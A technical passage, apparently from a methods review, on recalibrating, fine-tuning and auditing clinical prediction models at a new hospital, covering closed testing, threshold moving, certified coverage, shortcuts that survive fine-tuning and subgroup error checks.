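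For a model with $p$ inputs, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a significance level, usually 5%.
2. Test the full refit against the original model, with $p+1$ degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original and stop.
3. Test the full refit against the new intercept, with $p$ degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and stop.
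4. Test the full refit against the new intercept and slope, with $p-1$ degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise adopt the refit.

Each test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. The order matters because testing every update separately against the original would give several chances of a false alarm. With the closed procedure, a model that needs no change should be updated only about 5% of the time. In simulations the rate was between 5% and 8%, with the higher values in small samples.

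Suppose the hospital's model is a logistic regression with ten inputs, and refitting its coefficients on the thousand admissions gives a log-likelihood of −350.0.

| Version | Log-likelihood | Test statistic against the refit | Value needed for significance at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −386.0 | 72 | 19.7 |
| New intercept | −382.6 | 65 | 18.3 |
| New intercept and slope | −353.7 | 7 | 16.9 |

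The procedure rejects both the original model and the version with only a new intercept, even though the new intercept made the predicted and observed totals agree. It selects the version with a new intercept and slope. But that slope is the −1.8 from the earlier sections, which reverses the model's ranking. The tests compare only how well each version fits, so the staff still have to look at the coefficients.

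*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* sets out a rule with two tests. If the first finds miscalibration, the user fits an intercept and slope to 500 local cases. If the second still finds miscalibration after this recalibration, the user marks it as insufficient. The second test would probably not help with the dialysis patients, because the reversed predictions match the outcomes at both existing scores.

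Vergouwe and colleagues applied closed testing to three real models.

| Model | Local sample | Refit against original | Refit against new intercept | Refit against new intercept and slope | Version adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless prostate cancer | 278 men, 136 with the outcome | 326 (p < 0.001) | 7.3 (p = 0.40) | Not needed | New intercept |
| Death after brain injury | 822 patients, 281 deaths | 27 (p = 0.002) | 27 (p = 0.001) | 18 (p = 0.013) | Full refit |
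| Serious infection in feverish children | 2,019 children, 223 infections | 36 (p = 0.001) | 34 (p = 0.001) | 33 (p = 0.001) | Full refit |

The prostate model was developed in clinics where 20% of the men had a harmless cancer, compared with 49% in the new screening population. The model underestimated the odds of harmless cancer by a factor of about 13, but its calibration slope was almost perfect. Someone who compared the original model only with a fully refitted one would have found overwhelming evidence for changing the model and might have refitted all the coefficients. After correction for overfitting, the refitted model had the same AUROC as the original and a calibration slope of 0.86, so its predictions were too extreme. Refitting on only the first 100 men gave a slope of 0.76.

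In the other two examples, the procedure selected a full refit, but this raised the AUROC by only 0.01. With enough patients, a statistically significant difference can still have little effect on care. Conversely, when Vergouwe and colleagues drew smaller samples of the feverish children, the procedure kept the original model in 65% of them, even though it selected the refit on the full sample. A hospital that gets "no change" from a few hundred admissions can therefore conclude only that its data don't justify a change, not that the model is right.

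The procedure also doesn't always save many parameters. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) updated a model that classifies early pregnancies as failed, normal or ectopic. Correcting the intercepts and slopes took six parameters, and a full refit took eight. The closed procedure selected the refit, although Van Calster and colleagues recommend a full refit only if the local sample contains many cases of every outcome.

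The choice of update can change each time a model is reviewed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied closed testing at 24 quarterly updates. The procedure kept the current model 12 times, changed only the intercept three times, changed the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times.

Closed testing doesn't transfer directly to neural networks, because it is unclear how many degrees of freedom a fine-tuned network has. A hospital can still follow the same principle by using cross-validation to compare each version's loss on held-out cases, then keeping the simplest version that isn't clearly beaten by a more complex one.

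### Covid-19 screening at four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared moving the decision threshold with fine-tuning at four NHS trusts, organizations that each run one or more hospitals in England. They trained a small neural network at each trust to recognize Covid-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of patients arriving at emergency departments. They then tested each network at the other trusts on patients seen no later than March 2021, aiming for a sensitivity of 85%.

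Moving the threshold meant choosing a new cut-off on some of the local patients and leaving the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning meant continuing to train all the weights on half of the trust's training data, then choosing a new cut-off as well. The table gives averages over the networks from elsewhere.

| Trust | AUROC, original weights | AUROC, fine-tuned | Sensitivity as it came | Sensitivity, moved threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
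| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Averaged over the four trusts, sensitivity rose from 75% to about 83.5% with either method, so adjusting the threshold alone achieved most of the improvement. Fine-tuning also raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020, and a model that ranks patients better generally raises fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. But it required many more labels: in Birmingham, 93 patients with Covid-19 were enough to adjust the threshold, while fine-tuning used roughly 130 more.

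The original thresholds may transfer better than the study suggests. Yang and colleagues assumed that the new trust had no access to the supplier's code for preparing the inputs, so they filled in missing values and standardized the inputs separately at each trust, which alone can shift the scores. A hospital that receives this code with the model might start with a smaller gap. The Bedfordshire results also rest on only 29 patients with Covid-19, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by over three percentage points.

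Yang and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on each trust's full training set, twice the data they used for fine-tuning. These networks had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned ones at the three larger trusts (0.893 against 0.870 in Birmingham). In Bedfordshire, which had only 85 positive cases for training, the fine-tuned networks did better, as one would expect if the pretrained weights reduced the variance.

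### Kidney injury at six health systems

At some sites a model ranks cases poorly, and moving the threshold can't improve the ranking. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, trained a model at one US health system to predict kidney injury within 48 hours, then applied it at five others. At one of the five, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the same type of model trained on that site's own records.

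One reason was that the sites recorded different data. The final dataset at the original site had 38,920 variables, of which only 1,933 were available at all six sites. The model's second most important input was a code for an injection of the antibiotic vancomycin, which none of the other sites used. Higher haemoglobin was also associated with a higher risk of kidney injury at one site and a lower risk at another. A new intercept and slope can't supply a missing input or change the sign of just one coefficient.

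The large improvement from refitting at one site doesn't show that a small hospital should refit. That site had 19,542 hospital stays, 2,963 of them with kidney injury, about 25 times as many outcomes as the hospital in this example. A small hospital could first look for missing codes. Translating its vancomycin codes into the supplier's would require no outcome labels and might recover some of the loss.

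Song and colleagues also propose predicting the loss of AUROC without local outcomes, by measuring how much the joint distribution of the most important inputs differs between sites. With 13 inputs, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the loss at the five other sites. That is probably an overestimate, because they chose the number of inputs that gave the highest correlation and had only five sites to compare. When they repeated the analysis with other source sites and types of model, the correlation was above 0.9 in 16 of 18 cases, but the same difference in inputs could correspond to different losses.

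### Certified coverage

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how to divide labels. The study used five models that answer questions about medical images. It left these models unchanged and adapted a confidence probe, a small network that uses the answering model's internal state to estimate whether its answer is right. A hospital could accept answers with high confidence and send the rest to a doctor.

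The hospital needs a threshold above which, say, no more than 20% of accepted answers are wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues find one with a method called Learn-then-Test:

1. List 100 candidate thresholds.
2. For each one that accepts at least 30 labelled answers, compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. Each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.05%, so the chance that any of the 100 fails is at most 5%.
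3. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping its bound at or below 20%. If none qualifies, accept nothing.

Certified coverage is the share of test answers that this threshold accepts, or zero if no such threshold exists. Even with a flawless score, the bound used for a single model requires the threshold to accept 39 labelled answers without a mistake to certify a 20% error rate, and 168 to certify 5%. None of the 462 attempts to certify 5% succeeded.

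The existing probes were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. A site with $n$ labelled medical questions could use them all to certify a threshold for the existing probe, or use half to train a new probe and the other half to certify its threshold. The table shows the better of the two adapted probes, with one threshold for all five models and a tolerance of 20%.

| Use of the labels | SLAKE (radiology), 1,000 questions | GMAI-MMBench (many specialties), 2,500 questions | PATH-VQA (pathology), 2,500 questions |
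| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All for the existing probe's threshold | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| All for the threshold of the best unadapted score | 11.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Half for a new probe, half for its threshold | 37.6% | 9.3% | 11.4% |

Recalibrating the old probe separately for each model with half of the SLAKE labels, instead of training a new probe, gave 15.0%. The gain came only from putting the five models' scores on a common scale. For a single model, recalibration doesn't change how the scores are ranked, so it can't certify more than setting a threshold on the old probe with all the labels.

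The result can reverse for a single model, which is what a hospital would normally use. With 500 SLAKE questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a certified coverage of 48.7% with the old probe and 5.1% with a new one. The old probe already ranked this model's answers well, and splitting the labels between training and certification made certification much harder. For example, if a threshold accepts 240 of 500 certifying questions, at most 26 of the accepted answers (11%) can be wrong for the error bound to stay within 20%. If it accepts 120 of 250, at most nine (7.5%) can be wrong. With 1,000 questions, the new probe had higher coverage for the same model, at 64.9% compared with 54.1%.

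With 500 questions in total, using fewer labels for training also helped. With one threshold for all five models, training the probe on a quarter of the labels and setting its threshold on the other three quarters gave 14.5% on average, compared with 9.8% for an even split.

Without the bound, choosing the lowest threshold at which 20% or fewer of the labelled answers are wrong often leads to an error rate above 20% on new questions. This happened in 409 of the 778 cases that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested for single models. With certified thresholds, the error rate exceeded 20% in one of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8, chosen without labels, it exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 cases and was 72.3% in one of them.

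The certificate covers only questions like the labelled ones. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and the same images appeared in the labelled and test sets. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated images rather than questions as independent, the new probe's coverage fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the old probe's fell from 6.8% to zero. Another language model graded the answers, and no clinician checked its grades.

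### What the new probe learned

A probe can improve by learning which questions a model usually gets right, without learning anything about the images. To test for this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of each question and its category. On SLAKE, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the old probe and 0.835 for the new one. Much of the improvement in ranking could therefore have come from the question alone. But the classifier certified only 13.3% of the answers, so the new probe had also learned something else that helped with the most confident answers.

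They also replaced the images for 5,000 questions with unrelated photographs. If an answer stayed the same with three different photographs, the model had probably ignored the image. These answers were less accurate, so a well-calibrated score would have been 1.71 points lower for them. No trained probe was significantly less confident about these answers, before or after adaptation. The best adapted probe was, if anything, 1.4 points more confident, even though its training had contrasted real images with blank ones. The expected drop was small, so its absence may cause few errors on these questions. But the probe might not detect the problem at a hospital where the model ignores images more often.

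### Dividing the hospital's labels

The staff should first check whether the supplied model ranks patients well. If it does, as the Covid-19 networks did, they should use the labels to adjust the threshold or do a simple recalibration, since most of the available improvement comes from these. If the ranking is poor and there are thousands of labelled cases, fine-tuning or refitting is worth trying. If the ranking is poor and labels are scarce, neither recalibration nor fine-tuning is likely to work, and fine-tuning on a handful of cases can make the model worse, as it did for the fetal head measurements. The hospital would then do better to look for missing inputs, pool its cases with similar hospitals, or leave the decisions to doctors.

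AUROC is only a rough guide to ranking because it averages over all pairs of patients, while results at a threshold depend on one part of the score range. On GMAI-MMBench, two unadapted scores had AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.625, but 2.1% of the answers were certified using one and 7.1% using the other. The staff should also check how many true cases the model finds at the number of alarms the wards can handle.

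Labels for testing must come from the same thousand admissions. If the hospital only recalibrates, it can use 500 admissions for that and 500 for testing, which leaves 60 deteriorations in the test set. The fine-tuning plan in the previous section left only 24, so its test results would be less precise.

So fine-tuning has to produce a larger improvement for the hospital to detect it. With 24 deteriorations, an increase in AUROC as large as the one in the kidney study would probably show up if the staff compared both versions on the same patients, but the increases at the NHS trusts would not. The staff can choose which version to deploy by cross-validation on the other 800 admissions. They should save the test set for a single evaluation of the chosen version and the frozen original.

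## When adaptation reveals, preserves or conceals a failure

The final test compares the adapted model with the frozen original on all the test patients together. The adapted model can do better overall but worse for the patients who most need treatment. An invented example shows how this can happen with different adaptation methods.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 900 in group A with a true risk of 10% and 100 in group B with a true risk of 30%. The supplied model predicts 20% for everyone, and doctors start treatment at a predicted risk of 15%. Suppose also that outcomes match the true risks exactly, so 90 patients in group A and 30 in group B have the outcome.

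### Recalibrating the model for both groups

With the supplied model, doctors treat all 1,000 patients, although only group B needs treatment. The staff notice only that the model predicts 200 outcomes and 120 occur, a gap of 8 percentage points, and they correct it with an intercept update. The update multiplies everyone's predicted odds by about 0.55, so every patient now has a predicted risk of 12%.

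The overall gap is now zero. The prediction for group A is 2 points too high instead of 10, but the prediction for group B is now 18 points too low instead of 10. Because the new prediction of 12% is below the treatment threshold, doctors no longer treat anyone, including the 100 patients who need treatment.

The update improves most overall measures. It leads to the right decision for 900 patients instead of 100. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, improves from 0.112 to 0.106. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because all patients still have the same score. A calibration plot has a single point, where predicted and observed risk are both 12%, so the model meets the standard of moderate calibration. A comparison by group would show the failure more clearly than before the update, but the staff can make it only if they know which patients belong to group B.

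If the staff had instead raised the treatment threshold above 20%, doctors would also have treated no one, but the 8-point gap would still be detectable. That change would preserve the failure, whereas the intercept update conceals it from the overall checks.

### Fine-tuning in four situations

Fine-tuning can correct predictions more for some patients than for others. Whether it corrects them for group B depends on the inputs and the sample. Assume that training fits the recorded outcomes as closely as the inputs allow.

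If the inputs identify group B, for instance through a code for dialysis, the model can learn to predict 10% for group A and 30% for group B. Doctors then treat only group B, which eliminates the failure.

Group B might instead be nursing home residents at a hospital whose records don't show where patients live. If nothing else in the inputs distinguishes them from group A, the model has to give both groups the same prediction, and the best shared prediction is 12%. Fine-tuning then needs more labels than the intercept update to reach the same result.

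The hospital might also have taken its sample from wards that never admit group B. Adapting the model to this sample lowers its prediction for group A to 10%. The prediction for group B also falls to 10%, because the supplied model treated both groups alike and the sample has no group B patients from which it could learn a difference. That prediction is now 20 points too low. A test set from the same wards can't reveal the error because it has no group B patients either.

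Finally, the labels can be wrong for one group only. Suppose patients in group B often have the outcome after moving to another hospital, so the local records contain only 10 of their 30 outcomes. Their recorded rate is then 10%, the same as group A's, and the model learns to predict 10% for everyone. Every check that uses these labels passes, including a separate check of group B. Collecting more labels in the same way would only confirm the error. (Labels can also change because doctors act on the model, as a later section explains.)

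| Method | Situation | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Underestimate for B | Effect on the failure in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 20% | 20% | 10 points | – |
| Higher threshold | Any | 20% | 20% | 10 points | Preserved |
| Intercept update | B is in the sample with correct labels | 12% | 12% | 18 points | Concealed from overall checks |
| Fine-tuning | Inputs identify B | 10% | 30% | 0 points | Repaired |
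| Fine-tuning | Inputs do not identify B | 12% | 12% | 18 points | Concealed from overall checks |
| Fine-tuning | B is missing from the sample | 10% | 10% | 20 points | Concealed from every check on the sample |
| Fine-tuning | Records contain 10 of B's 30 outcomes | 10% | 10% | 20 points | Concealed from every check on those labels |

Fine-tuning can be expected to repair a failure only if the model's inputs distinguish the affected patients from others, the local sample contains enough affected patients, and their recorded outcomes are correct.

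These conditions can also be partly met. If a dialysis code marks 50 of the 100 patients in group B and nobody in group A, the model correctly predicts 30% for those 50, but predicts about 11% for the other 50, the same as for group A. The failure on the unmarked patients is now harder to find, because anyone who checks the patients with the code will see nothing wrong.

### Using the adaptation as a diagnostic test

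Adapting a model also produces information about what was wrong with it, most simply through the size of the fitted correction. In the example, staff can infer from the factor of 0.55 that the model overestimates risk on average. They learn more by fitting the correction separately for each ward, scanner or month. The factor would be 0.44 for group A alone and 1.7 for group B, so no shared correction can suit both. A factor close to 1 for all patients together can hide errors within groups. If the supplied model had predicted 12% for everyone, the update would have changed nothing, and group B's prediction would still have been 18 points too low.

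When the staff refit a logistic regression, they can identify the affected patients by checking which coefficients change. If one input marks group B, its coefficient rises from 0 to about 1.35, the logarithm of the odds ratio between the two groups. In the prostate cancer example, the coefficient for family history should rise. Coefficients can mislead when two inputs carry much the same information, because one can rise and the other fall with little effect on the predictions. A neural network's individual weights can't be interpreted this way, so the staff have to compare its predictions before and after refitting.

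A list of the patients whose treatment would change is also useful. The intercept update withdraws treatment from all 1,000 patients, of whom 12% have the outcome. That overall rate is below the 15% threshold, so it gives no cause for concern. But 30 of the 120 patients with the outcome come from group B, which makes up only a tenth of the hospital's patients. A doctor who read those 120 records might well notice that dialysis patients kept appearing. If the scores varied more, the list would be shorter, because only some patients would cross the threshold.

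The most informative comparison is between the recalibrated model and a fine-tuned one on held-out patients. If fine-tuning does better, patients with the same score had different risks, and the inputs contained some information about the difference. In the example, when the inputs identify group B, the intercept update lowers the average loss from 0.389 to 0.367. Fine-tuning lowers it to 0.354 and raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.59. Even if the staff never deploy the fine-tuned version, they can list the patients on whom the two versions disagree most, which in the example are the 100 patients in group B.

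The recalibration in this comparison should be as flexible as the sample allows. Otherwise, fine-tuning may do better only because the calibration curve was not a straight line. By this standard, the kidney injury model needed more than rescaled predictions at the site where it ranked patients poorly, whereas the Covid-19 networks needed little more than a new threshold.

If fine-tuning brings no gain, that is much weaker evidence. In the example, fine-tuning brings no gain when the inputs don't identify group B, or when group B is missing from the sample or its outcomes from the records. Even a real gain may be too small to detect. With 500 held-out patients, the improvement of 0.013 in the loss would have a 95% interval from about −0.002 to 0.029. The hospital would need about 700 held-out patients for an even chance of a significant result.

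### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

The supplied model may also have learned a shortcut, a rule that works in the source corpus but fails elsewhere. Suppose most pneumonia cases in the source corpus came from a hospital that stamps a code in the corner of its X-rays, and the model learned to associate the stamp with pneumonia. If the local X-rays have no stamp, the fine-tuning sample lacks stamped X-rays, just as it lacked group B, and so provides no examples in which the rule fails. Local test results could be excellent until the local hospital began to accept X-rays from elsewhere.

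In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues tested whether such rules survive fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other collections that contained no squares. Adding a square still made the network misclassify test pictures that it had got right without one. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the last layer, but it also occurred when they retrained all the weights. It did not depend on how many of the source pictures contained the square.

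Their explanation, which they work out for a linear model, is that training on local data does not change how the model responds to a cue missing from that data. Kumar and colleagues explain feature distortion in much the same way.

They found the same effect with less artificial cues. In one source dataset, dogs appeared with people and cats appeared without them. Networks trained on this dataset and then fine-tuned on pictures of cats and dogs without people remained highly sensitive to people. Ordinary networks trained on ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with the ImageNet category "chain-link fence". After these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no such category, laying the pattern over a test picture still shifted their predictions. The pattern had no such effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

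A local sample can also contain evidence against the shortcut. When the yellow square appeared at random in the fine-tuning pictures, training all the weights removed the response to it, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely. Fine-tuning was less successful with faces. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using data in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of young men, old men, young women and old women. Even after they trained all the weights, the network was more sensitive to gender than one with balanced source data. This sample met all three conditions for repair, so meeting them makes repair possible but does not guarantee it.

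### Overwriting a bias with local data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that biases can transfer, but argue that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct much of the bias. They trained one network to recognize gender and three others to recognize hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 pictures for 11 tasks, such as detecting earrings or bags under the eyes, and measured the difference in false alarm rates between women and men.

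The network that had learned gender was more biased than the others on four of the eleven tasks. A bias was more likely to transfer if the feature being predicted was strongly correlated with gender in the local data or was harder to learn than gender. The difference between the networks disappeared with enough data, about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Raising the proportion of women among the positive examples in the fine-tuning data also reduced the gap in false alarms between men and women. In the test data, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. After fine-tuning on data with the same proportion, one widely used pretrained network had a false alarm rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. With 30% women, the gap fell to 27 points and the AUROC stayed at 0.88. With 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC 0.85. Giving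 existing pictures more weight instead of collecting new ones helped less, leaving gaps of 34 and 17 points.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found biases when they trained all the weights. The fine-tuning data probably matter more. Wang and Russakovsky's pictures included both women and men, so they could contain evidence against the gender bias, whereas most of Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning sets did not contain the cue.

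The experiments on faces are harder to reconcile, because both teams had men and women in their local data. The results may differ because Salman and colleagues' source labels had directly rewarded using gender to judge age, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's source network had only learned to recognize gender. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate, while Salman and colleagues did not report doing so. The type of network may matter too. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow square experiment with other types and trained all the weights, these networks were more robust than the type in their main experiments.

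To change the mix, someone at the hospital has to know the cue and label it. Training on a mix of patients unlike the hospital's own can also disturb the calibration, so the hospital should recalibrate afterwards on an ordinary local sample. If nobody suspects the shortcut and no local case contradicts it, the hospital is in the situation that Salman and colleagues studied.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a network

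A model can predict correctly on local data and still rely on the shortcut. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so a network could get every answer right on those strings by counting "a" as before and adding one, much as an intercept update adds a constant to an old score.

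The networks appear to have done something like this. After training with a small learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons began to restore the ability to count "a". A simple classifier could also read the number of "a"s from the network's internal state. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. A larger learning rate changed the underlying computation, but mainly when the data did not allow the trick of adding one.

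They found something similar in language models they had fine-tuned to stop writing stories with a twist. After 30 steps of training to bring the twists back, between 44% and 88% of the stories had one, depending on the method, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists. The results show that fine-tuning can hide an old behaviour without removing it. Because the models were small and the tasks artificial, the results don't show how often this happens in clinical models.

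*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) tests for hidden shortcuts by altering the images. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which contained a small box whose position indicated the correct label. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives results for ordinary fine-tuning, training the head first, and a method designed to break the dependence on the box.

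| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Head first, then all weights | Method designed to remove the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No box | 75.7% | 70.6% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right answer | 98.4% | 88.1% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 21.0% | 73.4% |
| Picture from another class, with the answer given by the box counted as right | 83.4% | 70.7% | 8.8% |

On a local test set without boxes, ordinary fine-tuning would score 75.7% and the designed method 74.1%, so the staff would choose ordinary fine-tuning. But its accuracy would fall to 23.6% if boxes appeared in random positions. Training the head first also left most of the shortcut in place. A large learning rate made networks ignore the box, but it would probably also damage the features that made the supplied network worth adapting. The designed method needs labelled pictures with and without the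 box, so it too works only for a known cue.

Shortcuts may not be confined to one layer that a hospital could retrain. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained parts of a network on data with a shortcut and the other parts on clean data. No single part accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly picked up the misleading feature, while later layers mostly lost the useful ones. Because the pattern varied greatly between datasets and types of network, they advise against a general rule for which layers to retrain.

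### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have not settled the disagreement. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) used ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to build systems that describe pictures and answer questions about them. None of the 28 correlations they measured between the bias of each version and the bias of the finished system was statistically significant, and they conclude that the original bias is largely irrelevant.

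This goes too far, because the study could have missed considerable transfer. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and with ten systems a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. Ramos and colleagues found that the systems' internal representations became more alike during training. That may explain why their biases no longer followed those of the original versions, but the systems could have become alike and still be biased. The study is evidence against frozen layers as a general explanation for transfer, because CLIP itself stayed frozen and the researchers trained only a small network connecting it to a language model.

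Studies of language models disagree in a similar way. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares models on about 30 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and finds that models with the same pretraining resemble one another more than models with the same instruction tuning do. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) claims that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change bias features, whereas *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports that it can partly overwrite them. "Cannot" seems too strong, given how much the result depended on the fine-tuning data in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments.

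The medical imaging study closest to the example of the stamped X-ray is *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026). An attention head is a component that determines which parts of an image a network combines. In a network pretrained on everyday photographs, one head concentrated on the top left corner, where many X-rays have text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all the layers, the head still did so in 121 of those 123.

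Whether the head affects diagnoses is less clear. In a network already fine-tuned for diagnosis, removing the head changed the prediction for 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others. Removing two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information. The text may instead have had little influence on the predictions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

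Fine-tuning can add new shortcuts. If a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, a model may learn to recognize the machine. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that gradient updates can't distinguish what causes an outcome from what merely accompanies it. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, propose a remedy that would require the hospital's frozen copy of the original model. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components ordered by size, and discard the smallest. On a set of online comments, this reduced the performance gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They describe their evidence for why it works as preliminary. Because the method leaves the original weights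 in place, it shouldn't be expected to remove a shortcut the model had before fine-tuning.

Published results do little to help a hospital choose a safer way to train a model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted general models to medical images. It found no consistent ranking among keeping the model frozen, training part of it and training all of it. Only 173 of the studies had confirmed independent external validation, and only 10 reported on calibration or uncertainty.

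If the staff suspect a particular cue, such as the stamp, they can test for it by erasing it from some X-rays, copying it onto others, and checking whether the predictions of the frozen and adapted models change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that a plain grey patch over the text attracted attention itself, so filling the space with matching texture is better. If the adapted model's predictions change with the stamp, the shortcut is still active. If they don't, the old rule may still be in the network, as it was in the counting experiments, and further training could bring it back. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after every update.

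## Checking the adapted model for errors in small groups of cases

Erasing a stamp from X-rays tests whether the model relies on one suspected cue. To find other errors, the staff have to compare the adapted model with the frozen original separately for each group of patients.

### Local training that helped some classes and harmed others

*Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from colonoscopy. The networks in the study sort small patches of an image into normal background, low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal growth), high-grade dysplasia (growth closer to cancer), and superficially or deeply invasive cancer. Networks trained at a hospital in Sendai did poorly on 402 lesions from a hospital in Hirosaki, so the researchers trained new ones on the Hirosaki images and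 tested each on lesions left out of its training. The table gives recall, the share of patches in each class that the networks classified correctly.

| Class | Lesions in Hirosaki | Recall, Sendai networks | Recall, Hirosaki networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | – | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 20.4% | 65.4% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 67.5% | 41.7% |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 11 | 3.6% | 17.5% |
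| Deeply invasive cancer | 8 | 30.1% | 16.0% |

Accuracy rose from 71% to 77%, and the four other overall measures improved too. But recall fell for high-grade dysplasia and deeply invasive cancer, where a miss can do serious harm. The Sendai networks misclassified 18% of the deeply invasive patches as background or low-grade dysplasia, compared with 31% for the Hirosaki networks.

Part of the loss for high-grade dysplasia may come from correcting the Sendai networks' overuse of that label. They labelled 62% of the low-grade patches as high-grade, and a network that applies a label too often will catch most of the true cases. The Hirosaki networks were right more often when they labelled a patch high-grade (43% of the time, compared with 35% for the Sendai networks). The result for deeply invasive cancer is less certain, because all 6,234 patches came from eight lesions.

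The Hirosaki networks started from weights trained on the ImageNet photographs, not from the Sendai networks, so the study doesn't show what fine-tuning would do to a supplied model. Starting from the Sendai weights might have preserved more of what those networks had learned from 17 deeply invasive lesions.

### Comparing the two models group by group

The staff can look for such losses in five steps.

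1. Before anyone sees the test outcomes, write down the groups, the measures and the size of error that would matter.
2. Run the frozen original and the adapted model on the same test cases, each with the threshold the wards would use.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate.
4. Count the decisions that adaptation corrected and the decisions that it made wrong.
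5. Correct for the number of tests, and list the groups that were too small to test.

For the fourth step, suppose the original model makes 100 wrong decisions on 500 test admissions and the adapted model makes 80. Adaptation could have corrected 30 errors and introduced 10 new ones. If all 10 new errors but only two of the corrections involve dialysis patients, the adapted model is worse for that group. McNemar's test uses only the 12 decisions that changed in the group. If adaptation had no real effect on accuracy for dialysis patients, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. The staff should also count missed deteriorations separately from false alarms, because a miss usually does more harm.

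The split of 10 to 2, with a p-value of 4%, is significant if the staff test only one group. If they test ten independent groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group would need a p-value below 0.5%, and the split of 10 to 2 would no longer be significant. Testing fewer groups therefore makes real errors easier to detect.

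Staff can identify the groups in several ways. *Beyond Metadata* notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in groups defined by equipment, anatomy or demographics. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, using three approaches to measure hidden stratification. In schema completion, an expert divides a broad label into finer ones beforehand. In error auditing, someone looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar cases. If staff find a group by reading through errors, they have already seen its outcomes, so they need new cases to test that group.

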